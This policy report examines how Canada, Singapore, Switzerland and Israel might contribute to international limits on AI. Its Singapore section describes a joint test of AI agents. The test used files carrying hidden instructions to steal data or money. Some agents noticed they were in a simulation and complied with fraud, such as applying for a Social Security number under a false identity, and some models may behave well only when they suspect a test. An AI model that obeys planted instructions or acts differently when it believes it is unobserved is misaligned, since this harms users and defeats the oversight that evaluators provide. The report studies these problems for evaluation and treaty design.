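The idea depends on good estimates in situations that nobody has seen before. An agent may also find a harmful plan that its supervisor doesn't understand, so the supervisor probably has to be about as capable as the agent, which could be expensive. If LawZero spent C$300 million entirely on H100 chips, it could buy about 6,700 at the price used earlier, far fewer than the Swiss supercomputer Alps has. LawZero may save money by starting from an existing model. It would still have to persuade developers to use the result, or governments to require it.

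If Scientist AI works, a treaty could allow powerful agents only under its supervision. Canada would find this easier to accept than a ban. But a strict limit on training compute might stop LawZero from building a good enough supervisor, which would give Canada a second reason, besides Cohere, to ask for exemptions.

### Critics of the Canadian approach

Branka Marijan, a researcher at a Canadian think tank, thinks that AI for All treats a geopolitical problem mainly as an economic one. In *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, she asks the government to decide which international forums it wants to lead and how it will handle export controls and military AI, and to talk to states that don't share its values. The strategy has a chapter on alliances, but it doesn't name the United States, China or any of the other three countries compared here as partners. Carney's proposal and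 his meeting with Xi have since addressed part of her criticism. But Canada still hasn't published a plan for the subjects she lists, so other governments cannot tell what it would trade for American or Chinese support.

The reliance on voluntary measures is a more serious weakness. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* warns that companies may keep voluntary promises while the public is watching and drop them when competition gets harder. It notes that Canada has neither a clear oversight authority nor specific ways to enforce its policy on private companies. It also defends Canada for binding the government's own use of AI to published rules, which require federal departments to assess automated decisions in advance, tell people about them and give reasons. It argues that this is better than the American habit of controlling AI companies through sudden executive orders,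 and that Canada can adapt faster than the European Union. This is a good argument about how governments should use power, but the Canadian rules don't apply to Cohere or OpenAI.

Solomon has also avoided saying that Canada leads the effort, although the strategy says Canada "will continue to lead" on AI governance. When a reporter asked him about this in September, he pointed to planned rules for chatbots at home and to the money for Bengio. A week earlier, he had said no single country was trying to take credit for the board. His caution may be sensible, because Canada had left trade talks with the United States in August, and Washington might oppose a Canadian project more strongly than a shared one. But somebody has to write a draft, as Frank Aiken did for Ireland, and no draft charter for Carney's board is publicly known.

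### The government and Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, disagrees with some of the people whose warnings Carney cites. At a panel with Solomon in Montreal on the day of the LawZero announcement, he objected to Anthropic's request that Washington relax competition law so that AI companies could cooperate on safety. "It shouldn't be a few companies in Silicon Valley setting the bar," he said, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He suspected these companies of wanting rules that would keep competitors out. He also said that giving a figure such as 10 percent for the chance of human extinction was "extremely misleading" because nobody had calculated it.

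Gomez is right that these figures are personal judgements. There is no record of past cases to calculate a frequency from. That is a reason to distrust the precise number, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Governments also prepare for nuclear war without a reliable estimate of its probability.

Gomez's worry about large companies writing the rules is consistent with Carney's plan, since a board of governments could write them instead. Gomez also asked for a process with many participants. Cohere might gain from tests that applied only to models more powerful than its own, but it would lose from a low limit on training or from testing that only the largest companies could afford.

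Six weeks after the panel, the government promised to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. It now promotes the company, partly owns it and would have to regulate it. Gomez's opinions don't bind the government, and Carney has kept talking about AI risks since the deal. Even so, foreign negotiators have reason to ask whether Canada chose a proposed threshold for safety reasons or because Cohere fell below it. An independent Canadian regulator could make that question easier to answer.

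### Limits, standards or a seat at the table?

Nothing Canada has proposed since 2017 would cap the size or capability of AI models. The failed bill would have regulated high-impact systems, and the new board would test finished ones. Carney now sounds more alarmed, but he asks for monitoring, evaluation and shared lessons rather than caps. Spending also favours AI development, with the promise to Cohere worth about eight times what the federal government promised the safety institute and LawZero together in 2026.

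Canada therefore seems to want both common safety standards and a share in writing them. The two aims are hard to separate, because a country that depends on foreign models has an interest in knowing whether they are safe. If Carney wanted only to be included in international talks, he could have stopped at signing the Call and the Paris statement. Instead, he has put some diplomatic effort into a specific institution, though he has risked little so far.

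The board could restrain AI companies if governments let it block releases, because companies would have less reason to spend billions on a model they might not be allowed to sell. Even without that power, the board would help with a later agreement, since inspectors would need common tests and a way to exchange results. Canada could make the proposal more convincing by requiring Cohere to pass the tests before asking the same of OpenAI. Cohere has not publicly promised to hold back a model that fails.

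## What can Singapore's AI testing contribute to an agreement?

A board like the one Canada proposed would need common tests before it could judge any model. Singapore has been developing AI tests since 2022, first for companies at home and later with other governments' AI safety institutes. It has also brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. This work would be much more useful to an agreement that set rules for how models behave than to one that capped training, because testing a finished product can't reveal a larger model that a company has trained in secret.

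### Guidance and tests instead of a general law

Singapore has no general AI law like the European Union's. It has passed narrow ones, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates, and other laws, such as those on data protection, also apply to companies that use AI. Otherwise the government mostly publishes guidance and gives companies tools to test their own systems.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, launched the testing tool AI Verify in 2022. A company runs the software on its own model, for example one that scores loan applications. The software measures whether the model treats groups of people differently, which inputs most influence its decisions, and how well it performs on unexpected data. The company also answers questions about its procedures, such as who can overrule the model. The company then receives a report without a pass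 mark and decides whether to share it. Moonshot, a free tool released in 2024, tests language models with standard sets of questions and with prompts designed to provoke unwanted output.

A company that tests itself can choose easy tests. In 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up, started a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The government wanted to shape future testing standards and help a market for outside testers grow, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The testers examined whole products, such as a customer-service chatbot with its company documents and filters, not just the underlying model. A bad result had no automatic legal consequence, so the organisation could repair the product, restrict it or carry on as before.

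IMDA's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026 and updated in May, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access, require human approval for riskier actions, test the agent before using it and monitor it afterwards, as CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* explains. For example, a bank might let an agent pay refunds of up to S$100 and send larger ones to an employee for approval. The framework wouldn't give anyone the power to stop the bank from using an agent that failed its tests. But the bank would still be legally accountable for what the agent did, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

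The government has started to consider firmer rules. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, the digital minister, raised the idea of AI safety regulation, with aviation as a model, in a post reported in AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). In October she told parliament that the government was studying stricter testing, independently verifiable evidence that safeguards work, and stronger oversight for essential services and other high-risk uses. But Singapore does not require frontier developers to give it access to their models, so its testers, like Canada's, see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Teo argued that a rigid requirement might make companies share less, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. This is a reasonable worry, because Singapore is a small market that a company could skip.

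### A joint test of AI agents, step by step

Singapore's AI Safety Institute belongs to the international network founded in 2024, along with bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and narrowed its mandate to improving the science of measuring AI, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

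All the network's members except the United States took part in its third joint test, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on hacking.

For its half, Singapore's team collected 156 tasks, most of them from public test sets. Some came from chatbot tests, so the team changed questions such as "how can I do this" into instructions such as "do this for me". It also prepared 132 simulated tools, which let an agent appear to send money or post a message without any real effect. The participating institutes then translated the tasks and tools from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

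Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent should have refused them. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent should have ignored that instruction and finished the task. In a few, the user had overlooked a risk, such as a password in one of the tweets they asked the agent to post.

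Singapore ran two models, which the report does not name, as agents on Moonshot and recorded every step. Two other models then judged whether each agent had passed or failed, and people who knew the language judged the same records separately.

Judged by humans, the larger agent passed an average of 46 percent of the tasks, ranging from 33 to 57 percent across languages, and the smaller one averaged 23 percent. These low pass rates overstate the danger because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate a tool. About 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. With only 156 tasks, a 46 percent pass rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so chance could explain many of the differences between languages.

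Models did much better in an earlier joint test of chatbots, also led by Singapore. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, tested two open models in ten languages and rated 85 percent of one model's answers and 74 percent of the other's as acceptable. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the drop is only weak evidence that models are less safe when they can act.

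### Why the evaluators disagreed

In the agent test, the larger AI judge disagreed with the human evaluators in 15 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller judge in 23 to 41 percent. The AI judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, the agent started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human evaluators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished.

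Warnings misled the AI judge in the chatbot test. One user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair he had from a named man. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what such a test needs. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human evaluator thought the answer encouraged the user.

People also disagreed with one another about whether it was acceptable for an agent to send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. National law affected judgments too. Canadian evaluators decided that a prompt meant to test copyright violations was harmless in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016. Inspectors from two countries could likewise examine the same model honestly and reach opposite verdicts, unless their treaty defined a violation very precisely.

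In the British half of the exercise, the team gave each model ten attempts at every hacking task. On one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 in some attempts but failed them in others. If a treaty banned models above a certain level of hacking ability, it would have to specify the number of attempts as well as the tasks. Otherwise, a developer could pick whichever number gave the result it wanted.

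Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real. Another model might behave well only because it suspects a test, so awareness of testing can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is.

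In July 2026 the network published its first shared guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers choosing tests, scoring answers consistently and drawing out a model's full ability. The last matters for a treaty because a developer could otherwise make a dangerous model look weak by giving it poor instructions. The guide does not cover trying to break a model's safeguards, measuring how a model tends to behave, or interpreting results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

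American membership gives the network some political value, since the Trump administration opposes most global oversight of AI. It also limits what the network can do. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST (2026) wrote that its AI testing centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

### What American and Chinese researchers agreed on

Singapore brings in Chinese researchers through a separate conference. On 26 April 2025 it hosted the meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical AI safety research. *Strengthening global AI Safety* reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries took part. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

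The organisers started with a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of research priorities. They sent it to a committee and the participants, then revised it after written comments and in-person discussion, keeping the points with broad support. The final document had three parts, on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It emphasised research that competitors could share with little disadvantage to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information.

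This method makes agreement easier by avoiding the hardest questions. The participants spoke for themselves, not for their governments or employers, and left out AI policy. A Chinese and an American scientist can both want better tests for dangerous abilities while disagreeing about whether anyone should stop training larger models.

The follow-up meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth part on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had occurred despite efforts to prevent them. It also gave more weight to open-weight models, which it put 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and to models that can detect when they are being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for agents, such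 as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

The contributors in 2026 included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Two came from a research institute under China's industry ministry, but nobody from the American government's testing centre was listed. The meeting therefore connected American and Chinese companies better than it connected the two governments.

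One of the 2026 priorities is directly relevant to a restraint agreement. Bengio and colleagues want research on hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. For example, a chip might keep a tamper-proof record of how much computing it had done, which an inspector could check without seeing the model. Nobody has yet shown that this works across a large data centre whose owner wants to cheat.

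### Diplomacy among small states

Singapore also promotes its approach to governments with fewer experts. In 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a voluntary guide to AI governance that drew heavily on Singapore's framework. ASEAN added advice on generative AI the next year. Singapore founded the Forum of Small States at the United Nations in 1992, and the forum now has 108 members. In 2024, Singapore and Rwanda published an *AI Playbook for Small States* based on the members' experience. RSIS regards this work as part of Singapore's effort to present itself as an inclusive host that helps set international norms.

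The forum's members make up more than half of the UN General Assembly, so their support could carry a resolution like the one Ireland proposed on nuclear weapons. But they don't vote as a bloc, and many worry more about getting access to AI than about limiting it. The playbook mainly offers help with using AI, which is probably why so many different governments could support it.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong gave similar reasons for signing the Call for international oversight in September 2026. The Straits Times reported that he wanted Singapore to benefit from AI but thought the technology "must always remain under human control and oversight". He also wanted practical ways to find common ground and involve more countries. Singapore was the only country in East or Southeast Asia to sign at the launch. Two weeks later, Teo told parliament that the government neither dismissed extinction-level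 risks nor assumed they would happen, and that it would support international measures as the evidence developed.

The United States does not fully trust Singapore, despite their good relations. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that in November the United States began requiring export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore.

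### Would this help a binding agreement?

The answer depends on what the agreement prohibits. The table compares four possible rules with the evidence that inspectors would need.

| Rule | Evidence needed | What Singapore's testing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must test a model before releasing it | Test results from a trusted evaluator | A lot: methods, software and trained staff |
| No release of a model with a specified dangerous ability | Repeated tests by people with full access | A good deal, once governments agree on tests and thresholds |
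| No training run above a fixed amount of compute | Records from chips and data centres | Little: a test score doesn't show how much compute a developer used |
| No undeclared data centres | Chip tracking, power data, intelligence and site visits | Almost nothing |

A company that wanted to break a cap on training could train a large model at an undeclared site and submit a smaller one for testing. Evaluators could measure the smaller model accurately and still miss the violation. Voluntary testing makes evasion easier because a company can choose not to submit a model.

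Supporters of Singapore's approach can reply that institutions often begin with technical routines, as the ban on nuclear tests did. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, disarmament negotiators in Geneva set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could exchange seismic data to detect underground explosions. The group ran large international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments negotiated a complete test ban between 1994 and 1996, they already had a tested design for the monitoring system, and experts from rival countries already knew one another.

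The example also shows the limits of technical work. The scientists waited almost two decades for governments to decide to negotiate, and the treaty is still not in force because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it. The scientists also had an advantage over today's AI evaluators, because an underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, where instruments could detect a test that a government was trying to hide. A secret training run produces no comparable signal that Singapore's software could pick up.

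Singapore's testing would be closer to what a treaty needs if it covered inspections as well as models. Singapore could hide an oversized training run among others in one of its public computing centres, then see whether American and Chinese engineers could find it without looking at the models or their data. If the engineers missed it, negotiators would learn which promises they could not yet check.

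## Could Geneva host an international AI institution?

Geneva has most of what a city needs to host an international body that runs tests like Singapore's or sends inspectors to data centres, and Swiss neutrality would not be an obstacle. But governments have not agreed to create such a body, and the United States opposes putting one under the United Nations. Switzerland will host an AI summit in June 2027 that could start the process of creating one, but inspectors would need a treaty or a national law to give them the right to inspect data centres.

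### What neutrality forbids

The law of neutrality applies when other states are at war. It comes mainly from two 1907 Hague Conventions, one on land war and one on naval war. A neutral state may not join the fighting, let either side move troops or munitions across its territory, or supply weapons itself. If it restricts arms exports by private companies, it must treat both sides alike. In return, the warring states must respect its territory.

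Neutrality policy is what Switzerland chooses to do in peacetime so that others will believe it would stay neutral in a war. The Swiss can change this policy. For decades they thought UN membership was incompatible with neutrality, but in 2002 they voted to join.

Neither the law of neutrality nor Switzerland's neutrality policy bars it from joining an AI treaty. The 1907 Hague rules do not cover peacetime caps on training runs, and foreign inspectors already visit Swiss sites under the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A treaty that obliged its members to help attack an outsider's data centre would raise a neutrality problem. So would a war between a member and a non-member, because Switzerland would have to decide whether AI chips were war material and whether it could keep selling them to only one side. The Hague rules let a neutral state leave its telegraph cables open to both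 sides, but lawyers could disagree about whether a data centre is more like a cable or an arms depot.

Switzerland's reputation for neutrality is less secure than its legal position. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Swiss government adopted the European Union's sanctions. It argued that economic sanctions are not military support, and refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. Russia still put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly countries, and that August it rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral.

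For an AI institution, though, the opinions of the United States and China matter more than Russia's. Officials from the two countries held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and met there for trade talks a year later. Both governments evidently still found the city acceptable after the sanctions. China might become warier if it expected Switzerland to copy European sanctions in a crisis over Taiwan.

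### What Geneva already has

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in Geneva, coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and writes technical standards. It also runs AI for Good, a yearly summit on uses of AI. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is on the French border just outside the city. The Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 states, meets in the UN's Geneva headquarters. It has not produced a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996, partly because any member can block a decision.

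Geneva has a better record of hosting treaty negotiations than of hosting the inspectors who verify compliance. Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty there, but the chemical weapons inspectors are based in The Hague and the test-ban monitors in Vienna.

On 6 and 7 July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports attendance of more than 3,000 people and 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 people and nearly 170 states. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Dialogue is held annually for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and cannot cover military AI. A restraint agreement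 with the same exclusion would have a large gap, since a government could move a forbidden training run to a military data centre.

### How the UN's scientific panel feeds the Dialogue

The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates, and its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

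The Panel reviews existing research and does not test models. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments to ban anything. It presents the report at the Dialogue, where governments, companies and campaigners discuss it. The Dialogue's two co-chairs then write a summary of the meeting. In 2027 they must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. The results go to the UN's review of its 2024 agreement on digital technology, during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. The Assembly may decide then whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

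The Panel's first report came out on 1 July (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026), so delegations had less than a week to read it. The Panel warned that the evidence governments need to make rules may arrive too late to use (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). It also found no robust way to evaluate autonomous AI agents (Chatham House, *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, 2026).

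Governments at the Dialogue agreed on little that would help a restraint agreement. EJIL: Talk! found that the national statements contained very little on where states could deal with AI as a threat to peace. Access to the technology came up repeatedly. In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group that ranked building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, called the risks "very real" but did not want governments to "stop the innovation" (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Anyone proposing a cap on training at the Dialogue would have to persuade many governments that want more access to AI.

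### The summit of June 2027

The Geneva AI Summit, which is separate from the UN Dialogue, continues the series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In February 2026, Swiss President Guy Parmelin offered Geneva as the next venue, and the United Arab Emirates will host the one after that in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

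The Swiss government's two priorities are that AI drives prosperity for all and is used in a trustworthy, responsible and safe way. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda. It also names Fabiola Gianotti, an Italian physicist who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, as the government's delegate. Her job is to coordinate the preparations, help set the summit's direction, bring in important participants and encourage initiatives that could result from it. She has run an institution that many governments own together, which few AI diplomats have done.

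The published priorities include neither a new institution nor a limit on frontier AI. According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said the most important aim is to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who works on digital policy, lists the many existing forums and says he wants to bring them together.

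A summit could still found something. The table sets out the main options.

| Form | What creates it | Could the summit do it? | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Agreement among leaders | Yes | None |
| Network of national institutes | Agreement among the institutes | Yes | Only what national laws give each institute |
| Foundation under Swiss law | A founding deed and money | Yes, if donors commit | Only what developers accept by contract |
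| UN body | A General Assembly resolution | No, but it could ask for one | Usually none |
| Treaty organisation | A treaty that states sign and ratify | It could hold the signing, if negotiators had finished the text | Whatever the treaty grants |

An international AI institution in Geneva could be a Swiss foundation, an option people tend to overlook. Gavi, which finances vaccines, and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, are foundations under Swiss law with headquarters in Geneva. Governments and private donors set them up without a treaty, and Switzerland later gave them privileges like those of an international organisation. A foundation for testing AI could start within a year or so if a few governments paid for it. Developers could refuse to deal with it, so it would suit voluntary tests much better than a cap.

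### What a seat would require

The institution would first need a headquarters agreement, a treaty with its host country. Such a treaty normally bars the host's police from entering the premises without permission, protects the archives, and shields staff from prosecution for their official work. An AI institution's archives could include model weights and records of training runs, which a Swiss court then could not order it to hand over. Switzerland has signed many such agreements, and a 2007 law lets its government conclude new ones. But the agreement would not bind Nvidia or Anthropic, and an American order like the one of June 2026 could still cut the institution off from American models.

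The host must also admit representatives of every party, including those it dislikes. When the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to speak at the UN in New York in 1988, the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. Switzerland now applies European travel bans to many Russians, so it would need to use the exceptions for official meetings that such bans usually contain.

Secure laboratories would be new for Geneva's diplomats. If the institution wanted to run Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights would take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the laboratory would need at least 35 of them just to load the model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so the institution's own laboratory would need monitoring.

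Closed models are harder to test in Geneva, because a building that held the weights of the best American and Chinese systems would be a target for major intelligence services. Developers might insist that inspectors test the models on company premises instead. Geneva would then need only secure communications and a place to compare results, which would be much cheaper than securing the weights, but inspectors would depend on the company's machines.

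Switzerland has engineers who could staff such a body, including the team behind Apertus. However, UN salaries are far below what frontier companies pay, and Geneva is expensive. The body would also need funding every year. The nuclear agency, the IAEA, has a regular budget of more than €400 million, over sixty times the cost of the Geneva summit. The UN's AI Panel and Dialogue must get their staff support "within existing resources" and rely on voluntary contributions for extras such as travel. A treaty body would need compulsory contributions, because otherwise a donor who disliked the inspectors' findings could stop giving.

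### Vienna and CERN as models

The IAEA's member states chose Vienna in 1957. Occupying troops had left Austria only two years earlier, the country had declared itself permanently neutral, and both superpowers could accept a city between their blocs. The Austrian government and the city of Vienna then built a large complex for the UN, which opened in 1979, and they charge a symbolic rent of a few cents a year. The agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, outside the city, analyse samples from its inspections.

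Switzerland could make a similar offer, since a public foundation in Geneva already lends international organisations money for buildings. But it cannot supply the kind of agreement that preceded the choice of a host city for the IAEA. American and Soviet diplomats had settled the IAEA's statute in 1956, so the founders already wanted the agency when they chose its location.

CERN is a model of shared ownership. Its founders chose Geneva in 1952 over sites in Denmark, France and the Netherlands. The next year, 69 percent of voters in the canton approved the choice, despite a campaign by opponents who feared for Swiss neutrality. CERN now has 25 member states, which pay according to national income but have one vote each in the council. Switzerland pays about 4 percent of member contributions and Germany about a fifth.

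That arrangement might suit a joint AI laboratory, which some advocates of restraint want to do all training above a treaty's cap so that no country or company gets ahead. But CERN must publish its results and may not do military work. An AI laboratory could not safely publish a model that helps people build weapons, and its members would be tempted to use the model themselves. CERN's budget of more than CHF 1 billion a year would pay for a very good inspectorate, but it is little more than 1 percent of what Leicht thinks a coalition would need to stay at the frontier.

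### What could keep it out of Geneva

American opposition is the largest obstacle. The General Assembly appointed the AI Panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Canada, Israel and Switzerland supported a European statement welcoming the Panel, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate". A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to The Korea Times (2026).

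An institution in Geneva would not have to be part of the UN. The World Trade Organization, for example, is based there and is not a UN body. A separate institution would avoid the objection about the UN's mandate, but Kratsios was rejecting global governance as such. The US government would have to change its position before an institution in Geneva or anywhere else could do much for an agreement to restrain AI.

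The UN is also short of money. It cut its regular budget for 2026 by about 7 percent, to roughly $3.45 billion, and has been moving jobs from Geneva and New York to cheaper cities. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization, one of Geneva's largest international employers. These cuts leave offices empty and experienced staff looking for work, which would make a new institution easier to set up if someone other than the UN paid for it.

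Geneva is competing with other cities, including Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, nine days after the Dialogue closed, China held a signing ceremony there for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in the city. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), it had 29 founding members, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and eight more joined soon afterwards. China therefore already has a treaty organisation, while Geneva has a two-day meeting every other year. However, the United States is unlikely to accept inspectors based in Shanghai, so Geneva would still have an advantage if the two powers wanted a joint body.

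The European Union could compete with Geneva for research. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen announced plans for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, and said she wanted to repeat CERN's success. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* warned that Switzerland might have only a limited part because it is outside the EU. That risk has since fallen a little. According to *Status update* (2025) from SERI, the Swiss government's research office, Swiss researchers gained full access to restricted EU research calls for 2026 and 2027, including those on AI. They can now compete for grants, but this doesn't give Switzerland a share in a gigafactory. Exclusion would weaken the case for a joint laboratory in Geneva, because Europe's chips and money would be elsewhere, but it would hardly affect an inspectorate there.

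### Does the host get a say?

Rösti calls Geneva "the natural home for this work", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Hosting would bring Switzerland jobs, prestige and easy contact with other governments, but probably not much control over the rules. Austria has opposed nuclear energy since its citizens voted in 1978 against starting up the country's only nuclear power station, but the IAEA still promotes it from Vienna. In Geneva, the United States has kept the World Trade Organization's appeals body out of action since 2019 by blocking new judges, and Switzerland could not prevent it.

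Hosting the UN Dialogue in Geneva in 2026 did not give Switzerland a special role in its text either. The president of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write the summary. In 2026 they came from El Salvador and Estonia. Switzerland has more influence over its own summit, where it decides the theme and the invitations.

Chairing a negotiation offers more influence than hosting one. Switzerland's Thomas Schneider chaired the committee that wrote the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, although the negotiators met in Strasbourg. As chairman, he could propose compromises and decide when to press for agreement. Even so, the final text lets each government choose how to apply the convention to private companies, a concession made largely to keep the United States' support.

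## Would Israel accept international limits on AI?

Israel signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The convention does not cover national defence, so signing it did not restrict the Israeli army. About fifteen months later, Israel voted at the United Nations against holding three days of informal talks on military AI.

Israel would probably accept a cap on training frontier models if the United States accepted one too, because no Israeli company trains such models. It would almost certainly refuse an agreement that restricted how its army uses AI or sent foreign inspectors into military computing centres.

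### How the army shapes the industry

Israel conscripts most Jewish men and women at 18, and the army sends some of the best at mathematics and computing to technical units. The best known is Unit 8200, which intercepts and analyses communications. The army doesn't publish the unit's size, but press estimates put it at several thousand soldiers. Talpiot, a much smaller programme, puts a few dozen recruits a year through a science degree before they join military research projects.

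These soldiers leave with experience of very large data systems and colleagues they might start a company with. The founders of Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google agreed to buy for $32 billion in 2025, served together in military intelligence. In 2018 *Haaretz* reported an estimate that about 80 percent of the founders of Israeli cybersecurity companies came from army intelligence. The share is probably lower in AI, which draws more on universities. For example, two of the three founders of AI21 Labs were professors.

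Reserve duty brings civilian expertise back into the army. In March 2025 *The Guardian* and two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was building a language model from roughly 100 billion words of Arabic, much of it from intercepted conversations. AI21's co-chief executive confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the model as reservists. The army declined to discuss specific tools.

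Reliable figures for Israel's military AI research are not public, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates the country's total military spending at $46.5 billion in 2024, or 8.8 percent of GDP. Israel also spends over 6 percent of GDP on civilian research, the highest share in the OECD. Its defence exports were about $14.8 billion in 2024, and Chatham House notes that Israeli investment in military robotics and autonomous warfare serves both trade and security. A limit on military AI would therefore hurt an export industry as well as the army.

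### AI in the Gaza war

The army has confirmed that it uses a system called the Gospel, which suggests buildings and other sites to attack. In November 2023 it wrote on its website that the system produced targets at a fast pace. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

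The more serious allegations concern Lavender, a system for identifying people. In April 2024, +972 and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers, who said Lavender rated how likely each man in Gaza was to be a militant and at one stage flagged as many as 37,000 people. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although the army's own check had found errors in about 10 percent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

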